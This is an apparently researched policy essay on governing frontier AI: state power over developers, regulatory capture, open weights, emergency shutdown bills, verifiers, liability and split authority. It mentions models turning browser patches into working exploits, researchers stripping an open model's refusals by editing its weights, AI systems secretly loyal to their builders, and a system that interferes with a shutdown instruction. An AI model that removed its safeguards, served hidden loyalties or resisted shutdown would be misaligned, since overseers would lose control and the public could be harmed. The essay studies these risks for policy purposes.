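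Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning is troubling, because every AI company trains its own models and most supply updates. If a supplier's potential influence over its product is enough, a secretary of war could exclude almost any AI company that displeased him. He would still have to connect the exclusion to a security risk, but the court gave him a lot of freedom to decide what counts as one.

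On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the request was publicly known in early December.

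The designation has not ruined Anthropic, which listed its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small company might have failed before it reached a court if it had lost its military customers and all their contractors.

### Should elected officials decide?

The government has a serious argument. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that pays for them, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth told the company that its competitors "would never hold any veto power over" his department.

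Thayer (2026) defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier whose AI is critical to a mission should not keep control over lawful military uses, because an officer cannot stop mid-operation to negotiate terms of service.

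This is a good reason to choose another supplier before a model becomes part of a weapon, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The military's conduct also suggests the danger was not urgent. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed.

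The word "lawful" also limits the government less than it seems to. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the department decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the policy. Congress could address both sides' concerns by passing a law that limits autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Elected representatives would then have made the decision, and a company would have no reason to make it for them.

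The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic prohibited. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. The district court described the restrictions on the Pentagon as much narrower. If Michael is right, the department had more reason to look for another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for complaining in public.

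### When officials approve what models say

A government that approves AI models can also influence what they tell people. China has done this openly since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. Public AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state. Any service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules do not cover models that companies don't offer to the public in China.

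A 2024 technical standard turned these demands into a test. Developers prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Because of the last rule, a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything political, so the model has to give acceptable answers about subjects such as China's political system.

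The same assessment covers discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets, which many democracies also regulate. The case shows that officials who already have a testing system can easily add political questions to it. It doesn't show that a safety licence leads to censorship, because China censored the press and the internet long before it licensed chatbots. Open weights weaken this control abroad. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of China's DeepSeek R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

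The American example is more disputed. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its supporters point to an image generator that had changed the race of historical figures. A government department can reasonably insist on accurate answers from a product it pays for, and the order does not stop companies from selling other models to the public.

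Critics object that the order identifies one ideology to avoid, "diversity, equity and inclusion", so the officials who judge neutrality start with a political position. Companies may also train one model for everyone, and the government's preferences would then affect ordinary users too. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme.

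The secret review of new models gives American officials a more worrying opportunity to apply political pressure. A reviewer who could delay a launch over hacking risks might also complain, in the same meeting, that the model was unfair to the president. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the public would be unlikely to find out if it did.

### Companies that nobody elected

The strongest reply to these worries is that power over AI is already concentrated. A few companies decide how the most capable models behave and which customers get them first. Their leaders could train a model to secretly serve their interests more easily than any politician could. If the state stays out, those leaders keep their power and the public has fewer ways to restrain them.

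| | National executive | A few AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the leaders? | Voters, the legislature or the courts | Directors or shareholders, though some founders control most of the votes |
| What force do they have? | Police, prisons and an army | None of their own today |
| Can people leave? | Only by emigrating | Yes, if another company offers a comparable model |
| What law limits them? | The constitution as well as ordinary law | Mainly ordinary law and contracts |
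| What can they hide? | Anything they can classify | Much of their research and internal use |
| How might they seize power with AI? | Openly loyal systems in the army and ministries | Secret loyalties, or sole access to the best models |

At present, the government would be more dangerous than a company if its leaders abused their power, because only the government can imprison people. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms, but it could not stop him from excluding it. The balance would change if a company had AI far ahead of everyone else's, or if an army depended completely on a company's models and the company could disable them.

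The two dangers can also combine. Officials need the companies' models and the companies need contracts, permits and electricity, so they may find cooperating easier than restraining each other. A president allied with the head of the only leading developer would have an army and the people who could make its AI secretly loyal. This is the best argument against a single national project, and it applies equally to a private monopoly that works closely with the state.

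Boards and shareholders may not be able to restrain a powerful chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had more power than the directors because OpenAI could not build models without its staff. If AI learns to do the employees' work, a future chief executive will no longer need their support.

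## Do governments know enough to restrict the right things?

Even a government that never abused its power could restrict the wrong technology, or restrict the right one too early or too late. Officials have to predict what a technology will do before most people have used it, and much of the evidence they need may not exist yet.

### What a central office cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no central board could gather in one place all the knowledge needed to plan an economy. A shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty this week, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone tomorrow. Statistics do not solve the problem, because officials compile them by lumping together things whose differences may matter. Markets get round the problem with prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers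 use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

Hayek's argument also applies to new technologies. A licensing office cannot list everything a language model is good and bad for, because nurses, programmers and fraudsters find that out by trying it. If officials allow only the uses they have thought of, they will not learn about the others.

Hayek accepted that a body of experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, provided somebody could choose the right experts. A government laboratory can test whether a model can break into a computer, but it is much less likely to know what the model is worth to a small clinic. Prices also reflect little of the risk of rare disasters, since a company that sells a dangerous model does not pay for the damage to strangers unless a court makes it, and people cannot learn by trial and error from disasters they do not survive.

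In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike the gases they replaced. A cautious regulator would probably have welcomed them. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out only in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and governments did not agree to cut production until 1987.

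Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could later correct. For AI, his advice supports releasing a model through a company's servers rather than publishing its weights, and setting restrictions that expire rather than ones that last until somebody repeals them.

### How companies capture their regulators

Officials have to get the knowledge they lack from others, and the companies they regulate have most of it. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public.

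Large companies can come to shape the rules without bribing anyone. Suppose a licence requires tests and legal work that cost $5 million a year, regardless of company size. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The large company can also spare engineers to advise the regulator, who will naturally recommend the tests their company already runs. Some small rivals close and others never start, so the regulator hears from even fewer companies when it next revises the rules.

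Religion & Liberty Online's *The Technocratic State and the Last Frontier of Freedom* applies this argument to AI, with the hypothetical example of a young developer in São Paulo or Lagos who cannot afford the lawyers and registration fees. The essay gives no data, but there is some from American aviation. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a scheduled airline, and approved none.

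Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes in 1978. New airlines entered the market and fares fell, adjusted for inflation, while a separate agency continued to regulate safety and flying kept getting safer. The government could therefore protect passengers without protecting existing airlines from competition. Safety rules for AI can similarly exempt small companies, as some state laws partly do by placing their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An exemption reduces the burden on small companies, but it doesn't let them take part when officials write the tests.

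### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve something harmful or refuse something useful. In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide.

In September 1960, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration received an application to sell thalidomide in the United States. The law then let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the safety data were poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still holding it back in November 1961, when the drug's German maker withdrew it. The agency counted only 17 affected children in the United States, where the applicant had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

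Kelsey was worried about missing data, and later about reports of nerve damage. She did not suspect birth defects at first. Her delay protected American children because it lasted until evidence arrived from countries where people were taking the drug. An AI regulator could not rely on this kind of delay if a developer abroad published a dangerous model, since people everywhere could download it the same day.

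Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that too much caution can do harm. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

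The harm from allowing a dangerous product is easier to see than the harm from restricting a useful one. Newspapers could photograph the children whom thalidomide had harmed, but nobody can say which Germans died because of the extra coal smoke. Officials may lose their jobs for approving a harmful product but rarely hear from the people a blocked product would have helped, which gives them a reason to refuse too much. Companies have the opposite bias, because they earn money only from what they release.

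### Restriction or resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit and repair damage, rather than on keeping powerful AI out of people's hands. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

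Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, in which they include export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever harsher measures to get the same result. Criminals could ignore the licences. If most software relied on a few approved models, an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it everywhere, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer independent researchers would also have the access needed to study safety.

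They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, for example in email filters, web browsers and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

Some of these defences are restrictions too. A DNA company that refuses an order keeps the means of harm from a customer, and it relies on other companies to refuse the same order. So the disagreement is partly about what to restrict, because a model has millions of harmless uses, while very few people need the genes of a dangerous virus.

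Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their proposals would be risky if AI turned out not to be a normal technology. For example, encouraging open models and competition would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change policy, but a government that has encouraged developers to publish their models' weights cannot recall the weights already published.

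Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), suggests three signs that an intervention needs an unusually strong justification: it acts on harm that officials expect but have not seen, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that shut down Fable 5 had all three. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release much milder and think it could give defenders useful time.

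A government has to do more to build resilience than to impose a ban. One official can impose a ban by sending a letter to one company, but resilience requires thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to repair their own systems, and many need government money and advice. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government is not known for doing this kind of work well, and suspect that this partly explains the appeal of acting against a few AI companies instead.

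Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to build defences faster. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though he said the "d" could also stand for decentralised or democratic. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin prefers defences that do not need a central authority. Cleaner indoor air, for instance, slows the spread of a virus without anyone recording who is infected. Software mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws protects its users from both criminals and governments.

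It is unclear who would pay for all of this. Cleaner air in a school also protects the pupils' families and neighbours, so the school has too little reason to buy as much as society needs. In a 2025 sequel, Buterin also went beyond defence, suggesting that the world might need a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if dangerous AI seemed close.

### Can defenders keep up?

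Cybersecurity is the best test of these ideas so far, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Mozilla got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws the model found in its Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

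An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. Mozilla argues that attackers lose much of this advantage when flaws become easy to find, and declares in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Fixing a software flaw protects users only once they have the new version. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can sometimes see a fix before the update reaches users and work out what was wrong. Few people used to have the skill to turn that knowledge into an attack quickly. When Anthropic gave its AI model Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model built working attacks from eight of them.

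Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has also turned fixes that had not yet been released into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Mozilla has since closed a flaw that all the attacks relied on. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome in the same way and failed, though a better model might succeed.

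Suppose a repair becomes public seven days before users receive it. Users are safe if an attacker needs a month to exploit the flaw, but they are at risk for five days if a model can do it in two. A software company can remove most of that risk by publishing the repair and the update together, but it can't make everyone install the update. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months because some users are slow to update.

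Hospitals are often slower still. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the risk researcher Henry Papadatos says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps defenders who have skilled staff and can deliver updates quickly, but leaves many others in more danger, at least for a time. Narayanan and Kapoor now largely agree, and list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk.

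### Open weights: the hard case

Open-weight models make the choice between restriction and resilience hardest, because the same model can help both defenders and attackers. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it in July, according to The Next Web.

Open models give their users independence, let researchers study the weights, and can be cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared the costs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro on test tasks that both solved every time. Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. Both a school's security team and anyone who wants to attack the school can benefit from the lower cost.

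Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) makes the political case for open models in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*. He cites George Orwell's idea that tanks favour despots because they are complex and expensive, while muskets favour democracy. If a handful of companies controlled the models everyone used, they could filter what people learn and monitor what they ask. Open models that run on ordinary computers would make AI more like a musket. The comparison fails if one person with an open model can do far more damage than one person with a musket.

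Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave selected security partners access first. But Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it gains if governments distrust open ones, but Epoch AI's work on Firefox gives independent grounds for concern.

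An American ban on open weights would bind American developers, but many of the best open models are Chinese. Axios reports that the Trump administration has considered other measures, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for any security breaches. This might protect those companies' customers, but it would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights.

### How much time can a restriction buy?

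If officials keep a closed model from the public, they delay its misuse only until someone releases an open model that can do the same things. Researchers have measured in several ways how far open models lag behind closed ones.

| Measurement | What it covers | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
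| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It finds that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest, which would make the lag nearly eight months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the best closed American models.

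Another result suggests a shorter lag. Kumari reports that when Anthropic tested how often models could build complete attacks on a part of Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as too dangerous for the public.

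The basic calculation is simple:

time bought = the length of the restriction or the lag, whichever is shorter

If downloadable models lag closed ones by four months, a 30-day review takes up about a quarter of that time, and a 90-day review about three quarters. A year-long restriction would delay misuse for only the first four months. For the other eight, it would keep the closed model from law-abiding customers while anyone could download an equally capable one. If the lag were seven months, the same restriction would delay misuse for seven months.

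This calculation leaves out three factors that could lengthen the delay. Developers can train open models on the answers of closed ones, so restricting a closed model may also slow its imitators. The lag is usually measured from a closed model's release, so defenders who get access during testing have longer to prepare. The largest open models need expensive hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so an attacker with little money may have to wait longer than four months.

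How defenders use the time matters at least as much as how long they have. In the 14 months before April 2026, Mozilla fixed about 30 security bugs a month. At that rate it would fix about 120 in four months, but at April's rate it could fix almost 1,700, if there were that many to find. A review that kept a model from everyone, including Mozilla, would waste most of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if restriction can gain only a few months, resilience is the urgent priority. But Mozilla's record suggests that a few months of restricted access can be one of the best ways to build resilience, at least in software.

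Biology could be very different from cyber security, because a vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a browser update does. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a delay of a few months might end long before the defences were ready. Developers could refuse to publish such a model's weights at all, but every developer able to build one would have to refuse. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of publishing within a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 41%.

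## Can control be strong without being centralised?

If restricting a model for a few months can help defenders, somebody needs the power to restrict it. Lawmakers can make that power safer by putting strict conditions on its use or by dividing it among several bodies.

### Limits on emergency orders

Some constitutions make emergency powers harder to keep the longer they last. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60% of the members. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), in which the required majority rises in steps to 80%.

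In both designs the power ends if legislators do nothing. Under most American emergency law, by contrast, Congress has to vote to stop a president. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, a resolution to do so has been binding only if the president signs it or two thirds of each house votes to override his veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

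The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power to restrict AI models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An override would seldom work against the president who imposed the restriction. An order that expired unless Congress approved it would be a much stronger limit. De Mooy suggests a similar limit on reviews of new models. If officials repeatedly failed to report on them, the power to review would lapse until the legislature renewed it.

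The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed limits of the current American bills. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, this means a present or impending danger that the model will help cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The procedure has four steps:

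1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons.
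4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

The biggest weakness is the first 45 days. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law or the secretary's authority. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, so a similar shutdown could end before any judge considered whether the evidence justified it. The secretary would also issue the order, rule on the developer's objections and decide on renewals, the kind of arrangement the Venice Commission warns against.

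The bill's strongest limit is a clause that stops every other official, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one that shut down Fable 5 would be unenforceable if officials sent it for that reason. They might give a different reason, such as access by foreigners, and a court would then have to determine their real one.

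The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. The order would have no expiry date. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't respond within five days. The developer could also petition an appeals court without waiting for a final order, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

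*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the bill is narrower, because the power applies only after an incident, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut down or unintentionally killing at least 10 people. This makes the power harder to abuse, but it also means the power cannot stop a dangerous release in advance. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's tests.

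The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no emergency power. The draft relies on published safety frameworks, outside verifiers and whistleblower protection. It also orders a study of how the government pressures AI companies to limit expression.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
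|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a shutdown? | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security | Nobody |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has happened | None |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | Not applicable |
| Ordinary court review | After a final order | On a petition within 60 days | Not applicable |
| Does an order need Congress's approval? | No | No | Not applicable |
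| Licensed private verifiers | Yes | No | Yes |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Leaves them alone | Overrides rules on developing models for three years |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Great American draft became 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January will have to start again.

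In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

Trump could veto a law that limits what he can do about AI, and he has an obvious reason to dislike it. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Investigations do not need the president's signature.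 WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will use hearings and subpoenas, which might reveal how the secret reviews work.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

A government could also license private organisations to check AI developers, rather than checking them itself. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and the licensed organisations compete to find good ways of measuring and reducing it. Officials then don't have to approve each model, but the scheme needs enough experts who don't already work for the developers.

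California has considered two versions. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries and damage. AB 1405, a less ambitious bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence, and would give the public a channel for complaints about them. The state would learn from enrolment who the auditors are, but not whether they are competent.

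The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce.

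But the developer would choose its own verifier. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 20% chance of being willing to pass an unsafe developer. An unsafe developer would have a 20% chance of passing if a lottery assigned its verifier, but a 67% chance if it could approach all five before choosing, because it would need only one to be willing.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which auditors were instead assigned at random to some factories, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so spot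 checks might work less well on AI verifiers.

The FRONTIER Act would revoke the licence of a verifier that overlooked serious weaknesses. This is a weak threat when disasters are rare, since a lenient verifier could collect fees for many years before one happened. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Few small firms would dare to do the work without some protection, but under the bill victims could sue only if they proved wilful misconduct.

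### Making developers pay for harm

Liability does not require companies to get permission before they act. It makes them pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to look for dangers that officials have not thought of. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected cost is $10 million a year, and an insurer would charge at least that. Halving the risk would save $5 million a year, so the company should buy a safeguard that does this for $4 million a year.

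Now suppose the damage would be $500 billion and the company is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only $50 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million and halves the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

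Compulsory insurance cannot close a gap this large. Insurers rely on customers having accidents at different times, but a flaw in a widely used model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. American nuclear power has had a partial solution since 1957. Each site carries about $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to around $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at roughly $190 billion, about twelve times as much.

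In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make companies pay earlier, by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, which experts already find difficult.

Liability is better suited to ordinary hacking, where a developer can usually pay for the damage. Two bills that Crowell & Moring describe, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that break into their systems. A certificate like the one in SB 813 would weaken developers' incentive to prevent these break-ins, because it would protect them from some of the same claims.

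### Several authorities at once

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied places where no single authority was in charge. She called governance polycentric when many decision-making bodies are formally independent but take account of one another. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police departments and found that small ones served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, though crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale.

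In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. This shared management succeeded where, among other things, users helped make the rules, watched one another and punished first offences lightly.

AI already has several overlapping authorities, including American states, the European Union and national testing institutes. If one is captured or makes a mistake, another may notice. Congress would weaken this safeguard if it barred states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones, because everyone would then depend on one department. A federal minimum would still let California experiment with stricter rules.

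The fishermen Ostrom studied could survive one cheat because he took only some of the fish. But if one authority allows a model's weights to be published, the model can spread everywhere. Giving every country a veto would prevent this, but it would also let one government block a useful model for everybody.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply polycentric ideas to AI systems that influence society on a large scale. They treat these systems as a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises, and want each of the four to check the others. They ask who holds economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. An official who regulates AI only as a product might overlook its influence over what a whole population believes.

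The term "actor" is meant to describe what AI systems do, without making them persons. Even so, a company could blame the "actor" for a decision its own managers made. The framework also relies on the institutions of liberal democracies, so it is less helpful for dealing with a developer in a country without independent courts.

### Checking one fact without seeing the rest

A sniffer dog can alert an airport guard to explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is in it. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues call arrangements like this structured transparency in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). The designers of such a system decide in advance who may learn what, and for which purpose. For instance, a cloud company could tell a regulator which customers had exceeded a limit on chip-hours and nothing about the others. Encrypted DNA screening works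 on the same principle.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston designed a physical version for disarmament in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Firing neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors would normally produce an image that reveals the design.

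The warhead's owner loads each detector beforehand with a secret count. A detector that would record 600 counts from a genuine warhead starts at 400, and one that would record 250 starts at 750. If the warhead is genuine, every detector reads about 1,000 after the test, so the inspector sees a blank picture and learns only that the warhead is genuine.

The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on one already known to be real. A cheating owner has a 50% chance of passing one test, but only about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten.

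An AI developer might similarly prove that a training run stayed below a limit without handing over its data or methods. The mathematics exists, but producing the proof is still far too slow. Haochen Sun and colleagues report in *zkLLM* (2024) that it took them under 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had run correctly. Running a model that small normally takes seconds, and training a frontier model takes vastly more computing.

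A proof also covers only the records that the developer puts into it. It cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, so regulators would still need to count chips.

### Three keys out of five

The power to impose a restriction can be split, just as information can. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and a restriction takes effect only when three agree. They need 2, 5, 10, 24 and 72 hours to examine the evidence. In a real emergency, each has a 90% chance of agreeing. If an official wants to shut down a model for political reasons, each has a 20% chance of being fooled or frightened into agreeing.

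If the bodies decide independently, the chance that exactly three agree to the abusive request is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² ≈ 5.1%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three bodies out of five. Adding the chances that four or five agree gives 5.8%.

| Bodies that must agree | Time to act if all five agree | Chance that an abusive restriction succeeds | Chance that a needed restriction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
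| 1 | 2 hours | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 5 hours | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 10 hours | 6% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 24 hours | 0.7% | 8% |
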